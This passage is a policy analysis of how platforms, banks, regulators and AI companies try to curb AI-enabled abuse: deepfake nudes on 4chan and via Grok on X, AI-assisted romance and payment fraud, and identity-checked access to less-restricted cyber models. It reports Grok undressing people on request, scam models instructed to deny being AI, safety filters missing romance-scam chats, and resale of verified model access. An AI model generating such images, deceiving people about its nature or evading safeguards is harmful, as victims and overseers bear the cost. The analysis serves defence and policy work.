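The 4chan board was still busy the following winter. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 80,366 posts from it over 41 days between January and March 2026. That is about 13,700 a week, compared with an average of 10,300 in the earlier study. There were about 30 percent fewer threads per week, and the two teams collected their data differently, so this doesn't prove that the board grew, only that it hadn't collapsed.

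Cui and colleagues identified 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos among the posts. About 56 percent showed people who weren't celebrities, up from less than 5 percent in earlier research. Some of that difference comes from where the researchers looked, because MrDeepfakes allowed only celebrities and 4chan has no such rule. Still, most victims on 4chan are people whom other users wouldn't recognize, and they may never find out that there is an image to report.

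Neither kind of defense can do much about this board. Most of the videos came from Wan, and the largest share of the images came from the Stable Diffusion family. These are open-weight models that people can run on their own computers, where no refusal or account ban applies. The board isn't a business, so there is no merchant account to close. Volunteers make the images for strangers, and the most prolific one produced 780 in the six weeks. ISD found that other users call these volunteers "wizards" and that some of the volunteers say they do it for the admiration.

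Commercial services haven't obviously shrunk. The 181 sites ISD counted had more than 40 million visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. A 2023 investigation counted 24 million in a month across 34 services. ISD concludes that the market has grown, which is likely, but it also counted five times as many sites, so some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. Sellers have also appeared on ordinary marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* found 593 listings for AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a site for hiring freelancers. About 88 percent broke Fiverr's rules, and three quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. Not all of this is abuse, since many sellers cater to people who run accounts on adult sites such as OnlyFans.

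The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, sent warning letters to a dozen websites that month. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asks victims to report any platform that misses the 48-hour deadline. The duty should help people whose images are on large platforms with American offices and lawyers, but it will probably do little about Website A, which appears to use infrastructure in Belize and ignores removal requests. A victim also has to find the image before the 48 hours can start.

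### When Grok undressed people on request

In all these cases, someone who wanted a fake nude had to look for a tool. At the end of 2025, users of the social network X could request one on the site itself from Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that has a public account there. Anyone could reply to a woman's photo and ask Grok to put her in a transparent bikini, and Grok would post the result under her picture, where she and her followers could see it.

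Interest surged on December 31, after Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had generated about 312,000 images on X in the previous nine days, and it generated more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used AI to help examine a sample of 20,000 images made by Grok. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the group classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, including 101 that appeared to show children. At those rates, Grok made about 3 million sexualized images over 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that the group didn't assess whether the people shown had consented, so the 3 million must include some pictures that users requested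 of themselves.

Even so, Grok produced far more images than 4chan. It made three million in 11 days, or about 270,000 a day, while Cui and colleagues found about 590 a day on 4chan's requests board. The 4chan images were generally more explicit, and the board is only one of many sources. But most people who asked Grok for these images would probably never have installed an open-weight model or paid a nudify site. A refusal would have stopped many of them, even if a determined person could get around it in an afternoon.

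### How the restrictions came about

Around January 9, X limited the feature to paying users, but Ding and colleagues note that free users could still edit images on Grok's website and in its app. On January 14, xAI added safeguards against edits that undress real people.

ISD counted more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and the end of March 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most were posted in the two weeks before January 11. There were about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped complying. These were requests, so the number of finished images must have fallen more steeply.

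The restrictions probably caused only part of the drop in requests. Much of the activity was a fad that would have faded somewhat anyway, and it had already peaked before the safeguards of January 14. The safeguards matter more for the people who kept asking. In March, either thousands of users were still making these requests or a smaller number were making them repeatedly, and Grok apparently refused. No one has measured how many of these users went to a nudify site instead.

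xAI did not act until it came under pressure from outside. By mid-January, authorities in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had responded to the images. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its App Store, as NBC News revealed in April. It's impossible to tell which of these moved xAI most, but an app store is a real chokepoint for a company like this one. xAI could not have replaced its iPhone customers by registering a new domain.

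In this case, outside pressure worked by getting xAI to add model-level safeguards that it should have had already. The pressure could work because xAI is an identifiable company with an office and a lot of legitimate business to lose. The same threat would have no effect on the volunteers on 4chan, and little effect on a nudify operator with several spare websites.

The safeguards couldn't undo earlier misuse. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29 percent of the sexualized images of children in the sample were still accessible on X on January 15. Even when X removed a post, anyone with the image's direct address could still view it. Mike Masnick (2026) noted on the technology blog Techdirt that police later arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X had reported them.

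### Making the toolmaker responsible

Most American laws on these images punish the person who makes or shares them. Of the 63 state laws that Ding and colleagues reviewed, only five explicitly applied to technology companies. In April 2026, after that review, Britain made it a crime to supply nudification tools. In May, Minnesota prohibited anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it.

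xAI sued in July to block the Minnesota law as unconstitutional. Masnick, who has no sympathy for nudify apps or for Musk, argued that the company had a good case because the law was far too broad. As worded, it seems to make no allowance for a general image editor that tries to prevent nudification but has a user who finds a way around its safeguards. A company facing that risk might decide to refuse all edits of people in swimwear, including a customer's own holiday photos.

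Arkansas chose a narrower rule in 2025. Its attorney general can sue the developer of an image tool used to make such pictures, but only if the developer had no reasonable safeguards. Companies therefore have a reason to train their models to refuse, but they aren't punished for every jailbreak. The law evidently wasn't enough to make xAI add effective limits before the images spread, perhaps because one small state can't threaten a company the way Apple can.

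## Can messaging platforms, phone networks and banks hold back AI-assisted fraud?

Unlike services that make fake nudes, whose customers seek them out, fraudsters have to find their victims, usually through an advertisement, a message or a phone call. They then have to move money from the victim's bank account into one they control. AI makes the conversation with the victim much cheaper, but fraudsters still need a phone line and a bank account.

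### What AI changes in a scam

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting operations, most of whom traffickers had forced to work in compounds in Southeast Asia. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends someone online for weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, translated their own messages into languages such as Arabic and Portuguese, and adjusted the tone to suit the character they were playing. They used face-swapping software for occasional video calls.

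At one operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on finding victims and winning their trust. Senior staff took over when it was time to get the money, a stage insiders considered too important to leave to software. Insiders said nobody had fully automated the earlier work because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for access to a model.

A model might also do a scammer's job better than a person. In one study, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp for a week with two partners, one of them secretly a language model. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten did so for the model and four for the human. The sample is tiny, the human partners had six hours of training and none of a real scammer's experience, and the two partners recommended different apps. Installing a free app also doesn't show that someone would hand over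 their savings.

Safeguards did badly. One line in the instructions stopped the models from admitting they were AI. In a test of three commercial content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2 percent, and even those for the wrong reasons, though it flagged almost 98 percent of a comparison set of tax scams. The early stage of a romance scam contains only friendly conversation, and a human scammer asks for money later.

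### How much fraud involves AI?

Nobody knows whether messaging platforms, phone networks and banks can hold back AI-assisted fraud. The FBI's complaint center received more than a million reports of internet crime in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). The center linked 22,364 of those reports to AI, and they accounted for $893 million, or about 4 percent of the losses.

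That figure mostly measures what victims noticed. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* explains that analysts applied the AI label only if the victim mentioned AI in the complaint. For business email compromise, AI-labeled losses came to $30 million, about 1 percent of the $3 billion total in the FBI's *IC3 brochure*. Yet EvilTokens used AI at nearly every step of this crime, and someone who pays a fake invoice has no way of knowing whether AI wrote it. The label can also cover scams that didn't use AI. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-linked losses, and some of those victims may have mentioned AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading program.

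The FBI's report first included a section on AI for 2025, so there is no earlier figure to compare that year's with. Total fraud losses are more useful for judging defenses, since a victim loses the same money whether or not the scammer used AI.

### Telegram's ban on Huione Guarantee

Until May 2025 many scam crews bought stolen data, fake investment websites and money-laundering services through Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language marketplace on Telegram that held the buyer's payment until the seller delivered. Telegram suits such markets because, as Lawfare points out, a broker can set up a group in minutes under an alias, without registering a domain.

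On May 1, the US Treasury took action against Huione's parent group. Within two weeks, Telegram had banned thousands of Huione Guarantee's channels and usernames. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* reports that payments into Huione Guarantee then fell to almost nothing, according to Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Elliptic also found that Tudou Guarantee, a rival 30 percent owned by Huione, more than doubled its users and that its inflows reached Huione Guarantee's old level.

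TRM Labs, another tracing company, found much the same. Its *How Telegram’s Ban on Huione and Xinbi Has Reshaped the Guarantee Services* reports that volume at Huione Pay, the payment service that Tudou's merchants relied on, rose by 50 percent after the ban, then settled about 10 percent above its original level. A later Elliptic analysis, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Telegram Hosting World’s Largest Darknet Market*, estimated that Tudou and another market, Xinbi Guarantee, together handled close to $2 billion a month. These figures measure payments between criminals, not victims' losses, but they show no sign of a net reduction.

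Telegram could have done more, since the trade only moved from one set of its channels to another. Telegram acted once, under pressure from a government, and then largely let the successors grow. TRM Labs' *Huione Guarantee and Xinbi Still Operating on Telegram Despite Ban* describes the return of Xinbi, which Telegram had removed in the same sweep. Persistence worked on the card networks, where the software company drove counterfeiters off by complaining about every new account they opened.

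### Account bans and email rules

In August 2025, Meta announced that it had banned 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centers in the first half of that year. How much the bans cost scammers depends on the price of replacing an account. Gressel and colleagues report that scammers paid $70 to $100 for the identity behind a convincing social media profile. At that price, replacing 6.8 million accounts would have cost roughly half a billion dollars. The true cost was probably a small fraction of that, because a bare WhatsApp account needs little more than a phone number. Meta hasn't shown how many fewer people lost money because of the bans.

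Scammers also spread a conversation over several services, so no single company sees the whole scam. They often meet a victim on a dating site or social network and then suggest moving to an encrypted app, partly to get away from the first platform's safeguards.

Google and Yahoo changed which emails they accept. Since February 2024, anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to authenticate them. The sender's domain publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail and a key for checking each message's digital signature. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail fell by 65 percent, which meant 265 billion fewer in 2024.

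Part of that drop comes from honest companies fixing their settings. The rest should come from fraudsters who can no longer pretend to write from a real bank's domain. They can still authenticate a domain of their own and send fraudulent messages from it, as the sender of the fake payroll requests of June 2026 did, though spam filters can treat a brand-new domain as a warning sign.

### Why a verified phone number doesn't verify the caller

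Phone networks have the same problem. For years a scammer could make any number appear on the victim's screen, including the victim's own bank's. STIR/SHAKEN, a pair of technical standards that the largest American phone companies have had to use since 2021, tries to prevent this in three steps:

1. The caller's phone company attaches a signed record to the call, giving the number and a grade. The top grade means that the company knows the customer and has confirmed their right to use the number. The lowest means that it knows only where the call entered its network.
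2. The record travels with the call, although older, non-digital parts of the network drop it.
3. The receiving phone company checks the signature, and can then display a "verified" mark, show a warning or block the call.

A scammer who rents a real number can get the check's top grade. The check also doesn't help when a caller has a plausible reason to use an unfamiliar number. Rescorla describes a mother who paid $15,000 in 2025 after a deepfake of her daughter said she was in legal trouble. People recognize each other by voice and face, which AI can now copy, and there is no widely accepted way to prove who you are on a call. Rescorla suggests that as more calls carry signatures, phones could give stronger warnings about unsigned calls, as web browsers did with insecure sites.

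The American results are hard to interpret. Complaints to the FTC about unwanted calls fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024. But YouMail, which sells call-blocking software, estimated that Americans received a little over 50 billion automated calls in 2024, slightly more than in 2021. YouMail's count includes appointment reminders, and complaints may have fallen because people stopped reporting unwanted calls.

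Britain decided in 2024 not to adopt caller authentication, so it offers a rough comparison. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, breaks down scam losses by where the scam started. Multiplying its percentages by total losses gives £218 million in 2022 and £161 million in 2025 for scams that began with a call or text. These losses seem to have fallen without authentication, but the share of all losses with no known origin rose from 4 to 24 percent over the same period. If the losses of unknown origin are distributed like the rest, the fall shrinks from £57 million to about £15 million.

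### What a bank can check before it sends the money

The British figures cover authorized push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into making a bank transfer. Britain's main check is on the payee's name. When a customer enters a payee's details, the bank checks the name with the receiving bank and warns the customer if it doesn't match the account. The Integrity Institute's *Payments* recommends a similar step for payment apps, requiring users to give several details about the person they want to pay.

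The check works only if the victim is trying to pay someone other than the scammer. UK Finance separates scams that redirect a payment, such as a fake invoice or a call from someone posing as the victim's bank, from scams in which the victim pays the intended person, who is a scammer. The second group includes fake investments, romance scams and goods that never arrive.

| Year | Redirected payments | Dishonest payees | Total |
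|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220m | £201m | £421m |
| 2021 | £284m | £299m | £583m |
| 2022 | £241m | £245m | £485m |
| 2023 | £198m | £262m | £460m |
| 2024 | £160m | £324m | £484m |
| 2025 | £139m | £437m | £576m |

Losses from redirected payments have halved since 2021, even as cloned voices and AI-written emails became much better. Losses from chief executive impersonation, perhaps the best-known use of a cloned voice, fell by 53 percent in 2025 to £5.6 million. A name check compares the intended payee's name with the account holder's, so it works the same way however convincing the voice was.

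The check can't explain all of the improvement, because the largest banks had introduced it from 2020 and losses still rose in 2021. The table also looks a lot like displacement, because redirected payments fell by £145 million between 2021 and 2025 while payments to dishonest payees rose by £138 million. Some of that rise must come from fraudsters choosing scams that the check can't catch, though online investment scams were also growing in other countries.

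For these scams, a bank has to rely on delay and persuasion. Since October 2024, British banks have been allowed up to 72 extra hours to investigate a payment they have good reason to suspect. Staff use the time to talk to the customer, which some call "breaking the spell". These conversations often fail with investment scams because the victim trusts the payee. The first payments also tend to be small enough to look normal.

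### Making banks refund the victims

In October 2024 Britain also began requiring banks to refund victims. The sending and receiving banks split each refund equally, up to £85,000 per claim. The regulator lowered this limit from a planned £415,000 after objections from parts of the industry, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. A bank may deduct up to £100 or refuse a customer who was extremely careless. The rule covers only transfers within Britain by consumers, very small businesses and charities.

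The rule benefited victims. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that banks refunded £316 million in its first 18 months, or 88 percent of the losses it covered. They rejected only 3 percent of claims on the grounds that the customer had been careless.

There is more disagreement about whether fraud has fallen. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that losses were 21 percent lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Three weeks earlier, UK Finance had reported a 19 percent increase in 2025.

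Most of the disagreement is about how to date losses. Suppose someone sends money to a fake investment fund in March 2024, realizes it is fake in August 2025 and gets an answer from the bank that September. Frontier counts the loss in 2024, before the rule, and UK Finance counts it in 2025. Frontier's method is the right one for testing the rule, but to compare like with like, it had to leave out scams that victims took more than six months to report. Investment scams, the largest category, can take 18 months on average to report, so UK Finance fairly objects that the evaluation provides little evidence about them.

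The rule applied to every bank at once, leaving no unaffected group to compare against, so Frontier looked at which banks improved. The five that had received the most fraud for their size cut their rates by 52 to 94 percent, while none of the five that had received the least cut its rate by more than 23 percent. Banks tend to improve after an unusually bad year, but the worst had been receiving at least 25 times as much fraud, relative to their payments, as the best, which is too large a gap to be bad luck. The banks with the worst records had the most to lose from the new rule, which is plausibly why they improved.

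Some of the fraud moved. Losses on transfers abroad, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that, the net reduction is

£73 million − £39 million = £34 million a year

This is rough because the two figures use different dates. Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges also rose, from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began before the rule, and Frontier's total already includes many of those payments. Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention and administration. Frontier's most cautious calculation, which adds an estimated £18 million for scams that victims hadn't yet reported, puts the net benefit between −£4 million and £8 million. Frontier believes the true figure is higher because fraud would probably have grown without the rule.

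### Australia and Singapore

Australia reduced its losses without requiring refunds. Reported scam losses fell from A$2.74 billion in 2023 to A$2.03 billion in 2024, after the government opened a center where banks, phone companies and platforms share information about scams. In February 2025, Parliament passed a law that places duties on all three industries and sets fines of up to A$50 million, but that was too late to explain the fall.

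Since December 2024, Singapore has assigned losses from phishing scams according to fault. A bank that neglects its duties, such as alerting customers to transactions, must cover the loss. If the bank met its duties but the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both met theirs, the customer bears the loss. Singapore's scam losses fell by 12.6 percent in the first half of 2025, to S$456 million, but the rule probably had little to do with most of that fall because it excludes payments that victims made themselves.

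### Who has a reason to stop a scam?

In Britain, several banks that hadn't previously promised refunds told Frontier that the prospect of paying refunds had prompted new spending. At one of them, the chief executive led a review that brought in new detection models and holds on risky payments, and losses were about half the forecast. Frontier found little evidence that the regulator's published ranking of how well banks handled fraud had changed what they did.

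Social media companies and phone networks don't bear the same fraud costs as banks. According to UK Finance, 66 percent of British cases start online, though these account for only 32 percent of losses because many are small purchase scams. Its member banks would benefit if others shared the cost, but they have a point that the companies where scams start are best placed to act. In one trial, a large platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent ads after the banks shared their intelligence with it.

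In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal Meta documents that help explain the platforms' side. Meta had estimated in late 2024 that about 10 percent of its revenue that year, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It banned an advertiser only when its systems were at least 95 percent certain of fraud, and charged suspicious advertisers below that threshold higher rates.

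If 1,000 advertisers each have a 90 percent chance of being fraudulent, about 900 are scammers, and under that policy all 1,000 keep advertising. A high threshold protects the roughly 100 honest ones. But Meta kept the advertising income while victims and their banks took the loss, so its incentive was the opposite of the payment companies' in the Steam and itch.io cases.

Meta responded that the documents gave a selective view and the 10 percent estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. The company didn't provide a corrected figure. It also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58 percent in 18 months.

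Making platforms refund victims might change their behavior as it changed the banks', but fines might not. According to one of the documents, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam ads, while it expected penalties of up to $1 billion. Unlike a fine, the cost of refunds grows with every scam. In Britain, 32 percent of 2025 losses comes to about £184 million, so a platform that had to pay even half of its share would have a reason to lower that 95 percent threshold.

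It is hard to decide which platform owes the money. A bank transfer has one sender and one recipient, but a scam might begin with a Facebook ad, continue on WhatsApp and end on a fake trading site. UK Finance relies on victims to say where a scam began, and they don't always know. In November 2025, European Union negotiators agreed on a narrower rule that requires a platform to repay the bank if someone reported the fraudulent content and the platform left it up. This avoids some of the dispute over where a scam began, but it doesn't cover an ad that nobody reports until the money has gone.

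Seers's *Britain's banks see fraud cases spike after refund rules take effect* reports that the rise in losses revived calls for the government to act against platforms such as Meta. Britain is trying publicity first. In *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme*, the Payment Systems Regulator promises data by the end of 2026 on which platforms fraudsters use. If platforms respond to a ranking the way banks did, it won't change much until it carries financial consequences.

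## What do identity checks add, and where do they fail?

Refund rules give banks a reason to shut out fraudsters, but a fraudster who loses one account can usually open another. Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", require people to prove who they are before they get access. They can make each new account more expensive to open, make bans harder to evade and give the police a name to look for.

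These benefits need different amounts of proof. A code texted to a phone is enough to make an account cost something. A ban lasts only if the company can recognize a banned person who comes back, which requires something each person has only one of, such as a face or a passport number. Prosecution also requires the name to be real and the person to live where the police can reach them. A verified name would make it easier to bring cases like those against people who used Grok to make sexual images of children, but wouldn't help much against a gang abroad that uses other people's passports.

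App stores, AI companies and cloud providers can all check identities, and so can companies that make DNA to order.

### What a fake account costs

*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts* followed the black market in Google accounts for ten months. The researchers bought 4,695 accounts that sellers had verified by phone, and Google gave them a random sample of 300,000 phone-verified accounts. Google's check was supposed to force sellers to pay for phone numbers, but many used free internet phone services. Others used short-lived numbers from India and Indonesia, probably supplied by workers paid to pass the check by hand. As these cheap numbers spread, the price of an account fell by 30 to 40 percent.

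Google responded by penalizing the phone companies whose numbers sellers abused most, and prices returned to their earlier level. The sellers then looked for new suppliers. When the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts, only 12 percent used numbers from Bandwidth.com, down from 80 percent, and some used internet phone services they hadn't seen before. The researchers recommend watching black-market prices as an early warning that a defense is failing. This is a good idea because a company can ban more accounts every month while attackers find them cheaper to replace.

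Phone checks are still cheap to pass in most places. Particle.news' *Cambridge Index Reveals Pennies‑Per‑Number SMS Market Enabling Fake Accounts* describes an index, launched in December 2025, of what it costs to get a fake account past a phone check in 197 countries. Many checks cost a few cents to pass. The price is close to $5 in Japan and around $3 in Australia, where SIM cards cost more and are more tightly regulated. The price also varies by platform. With an American number, it is about $3 for WhatsApp and 8 cents for X. At $3 each, replacing the 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts that Meta banned in early 2025 would cost about $20 million.

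Whether such prices deter anyone depends on how much an account earns before the platform closes it. Suppose a spam account earns $2 a day and lasts ten days, for a total of $20. An 8-cent check barely matters, and a $3 check reduces the profit by 15 percent. If the platform bans the account after one day, the $3 check makes the account lose money. Phone checks and fast bans therefore work much better together. Neither phone checks nor fast bans will deter someone who hopes to steal $50,000 with a single account.

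Criminals can also buy accounts that have passed stricter checks. DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* describes online shops that advertise pre-verified accounts at PayPal, Stripe and Bank of America, and one that sells Gmail accounts from about $1.37.

### Google's check on Android developers

Criminals use sideloading, which means installing Android apps from outside Google's store, to spread fake apps under other companies' names. Google now wants Android developers to prove who they are. According to 9to5Google, one purpose is to make it harder for developers of harmful apps to release another soon after Google removes the first.

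Android's new sideloading rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on September 30, 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They will apply worldwide from January 2027, according to *Android’s controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026). People can still sideload an app from an unverified developer, but only after several extra steps and a 24-hour wait.

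The wait before installation may protect people more than the identity check does, because a scammer who talks someone into installing a fake banking app has to keep them convinced until the next day. British banks similarly delay suspicious payments to investigate them.

When Google (2025) announced the plan, its main evidence was that it had found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on its own store. Google's *Android developer verification* later raised the figure to over 90 times. These numbers show that sideloading is risky, but not that anonymity is the reason, because some of the difference must come from Google reviewing and scanning the apps in its store. Android Authority thought that the change would probably do some good, but that its effect wouldn't be known until the rules were fully in force.

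The staggered rollout could provide a better test, because researchers could compare malware rates in the four countries with rates elsewhere, as Microsoft compared Windows 7 with XP after turning off AutoRun. However, Google says the first phase covers installations from seven app stores, including Samsung's and Xiaomi's, and it plans to cover all apps only in 2027. If most of the malware comes from websites, a comparison this autumn could show little change even if the full rules later work well.

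Independent developers object that Google is making itself the gatekeeper for apps it doesn't distribute. Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rules, complains that developers will have to register with Google, sign its contract, pay a fee and hand over government ID. F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, calls the rules an "existential threat". The campaign also warns on its website that Google will block every unregistered app with no way to opt out. That is wrong as long as the 24-hour route exists, but a volunteer's app would probably lose many new users because of the delay.

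As a concession, Google offers students, teachers and hobbyists a limited account that requires no ID or fee and lets them share apps with up to 20 devices. That is enough for a class project but not for a public app whose author has good reason to stay anonymous, such as a tool for getting around censorship. A volunteer who earns nothing from an app may give up rather than verify their identity, but a criminal who expects to make money from a fake app can buy someone else's identity.

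### How verified access to AI models works

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse risky cybersecurity requests by default, but the companies make exceptions for people whose identity they have checked. According to SecurityBrief, OpenAI reasons that access should depend on who is using the model, how they are using it and what other signs of trust are available.

An identity check lowers p, the share of people asking who are malicious. Refusing is better when p × H > (1 − p) × B, where H is the harm that refusing prevents per malicious user and B is the benefit that answering gives each honest user. Suppose the request is for a working attack on a known software flaw, and H is 100 times B. If 5 percent of the anonymous users who ask are malicious, the expected harm per request is 5B and the expected benefit is 0.95B, so the model should refuse. If only 0.1 percent of the verified professionals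 who ask are malicious, the harm falls to 0.1B and the benefit is about B, so the model should answer. But if H is 10,000 times B, the expected harm is 10B even among the professionals, and the model should refuse them too.

OpenAI launched its program in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. Many defenders were facing high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI divided the program, now called Daybreak, into two tiers. Anthropic introduced three tiers in October for its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table shows who could apply in late 2026 and what each tier unlocked, according to OpenAI and to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

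| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, for work such as malware analysis |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, plus the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organizations | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malware and confirming software flaws |
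| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Authorized penetration testing and building working attacks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, for up to 25 users | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that a company called Persona checks the applicant's government ID, and that OpenAI also considers signals such as the device's condition. The applicant then needs a physical security key to log in. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and aims to decide within two days.

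Organizations have to provide more evidence to qualify for the higher tiers. A penetration testing firm applying for Red Team Access needs a recognized accreditation or something similar, such as public credit for a recently discovered flaw. A smaller firm without such credentials can qualify if it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified testers and documents recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access.

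Approval doesn't remove every restriction. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious purpose in all three tiers. OpenAI's exceptions stay off until an administrator turns them on for particular users or projects, according to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. An approved bank can therefore give its security team more freedom while the model keeps refusing the same requests from everyone else there.

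Verified users also give up some confidentiality. Anthropic requires most of them to let it retain their data to check for misuse, though organizations with an existing exemption can avoid this for internal work. OpenAI monitors Daybreak users, and approval doesn't automatically include "zero data retention", under which the provider keeps no record of requests. Retained records help a company notice when an approved user starts attacking third parties and link the evidence to a name.

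### Results so far

Verified access reduces refusals much more when it includes a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed advanced requests, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with verified access through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a separate version that OpenAI trained to refuse less and offers through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 percent. Blue made little difference because it removed only the filters around Sol, not the refusals trained into the model.

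Models with fewer restrictions have also found many software flaws. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, and Google issued a fix. The same model found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system's core that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. A newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026).

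OpenAI made these discoveries itself, so they show what the models can do for trusted users but not how well the checks keep other people out. The best evidence from a customer comes from the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security company with early access, who said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved in weeks. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have published how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users it later catches misusing their access. Without those numbers, outsiders can't estimate p for verified users.

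Approving the wrong person also matters more as the models improve. GPT-6 Cyber built working attacks for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber's cyber abilities Critical, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber, and at first offered the model only to selected Daybreak Red customers. In *GPT‑6 Cyber*, OpenAI says it also trained the model to stay within the limits a researcher sets. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, the company acknowledges that it can't rely on vetted access alone.

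### Checking who rents computing power

None of these checks affects someone who downloads an open-weight model. But most people would have to rent hardware to run the largest ones, so cloud companies could check identities instead. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and report any who train large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

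Requiring companies that rent out AI chips to check customers' identities would be more useful against someone training a powerful model than against someone running one. At $2 an hour per chip, an eight-chip server costs about $11,700 a month, an ordinary bill for a start-up, so a rule that spared small businesses by checking only large customers would usually spare a phishing gang too. Even if the rule covered every customer, it would miss people who run models on their own computers, and the gang could rent from a company in another country.

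Identity checks can also fail when accounts are resold, because the provider may know who opened an account but not who is using it. One shop that DomainTools found sells Amazon cloud accounts and claims more than 2,500 sales. Its three price levels seem to reflect how much computing the buyer can use.

### Borrowed identities and resold access

An identity check at sign-up establishes who opened an account, but someone else may be using it. TrustDecision's *The Token Arbitrage Economy* describes a gray market in discounted access to AI models. Sellers open accounts in bulk with stolen cards or free trial credits and connect them to a gateway, a server that passes customers' requests on to the AI company. The company sees only the seller's accounts, and the customers never have to identify themselves.

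TrustDecision sells fraud prevention, and its article relies heavily on one user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, so it's poor evidence of how large this market is. The post does show that bans can hurt buyers, since the user reported losing about $25,000 after AI companies abruptly closed the accounts behind their discounted access.

A full identity check would make these networks much more expensive to run. The network that had more than 20,000 fraudulent Claude accounts at once could have passed 20,000 phone checks for $1,600 at X's price of 8 cents each. The same number of identities would cost $1.4 million to $2 million at the $70 to $100 each that romance scammers pay. The seller would also lose each identity after a ban, if the company could recognize it.

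Renting out one approved account might be more profitable than running thousands of ordinary ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers from sharing verified access with outsiders without separate permission, and both companies have added technical obstacles. OpenAI requires physical keys whose login credential can't be copied to another device. By default, companies using GPT-6 Cyber through OpenAI's API can connect only from approved IP addresses. These measures make a verified account hard to steal, but its owner could still log in and pass on a stranger's requests. To catch that, the provider has to notice a change in the account's behavior.

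AI also makes the checks easier to fool. An image model can produce a realistic picture of a driver's license, and romance scammers already use face-swapping software on video calls. Anthropic's requirements for a physical document and a live selfie make this harder, but a camera still sends only images, which can be faked. Records that the applicant doesn't control are safer. For the higher tiers, Anthropic prefers links to public registries and certification directories, and warns that a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. It accepts redacted test reports in some applications. A language model could write a plausible report, but a fake one wouldn't be enough by itself because Anthropic also asks for other proof.

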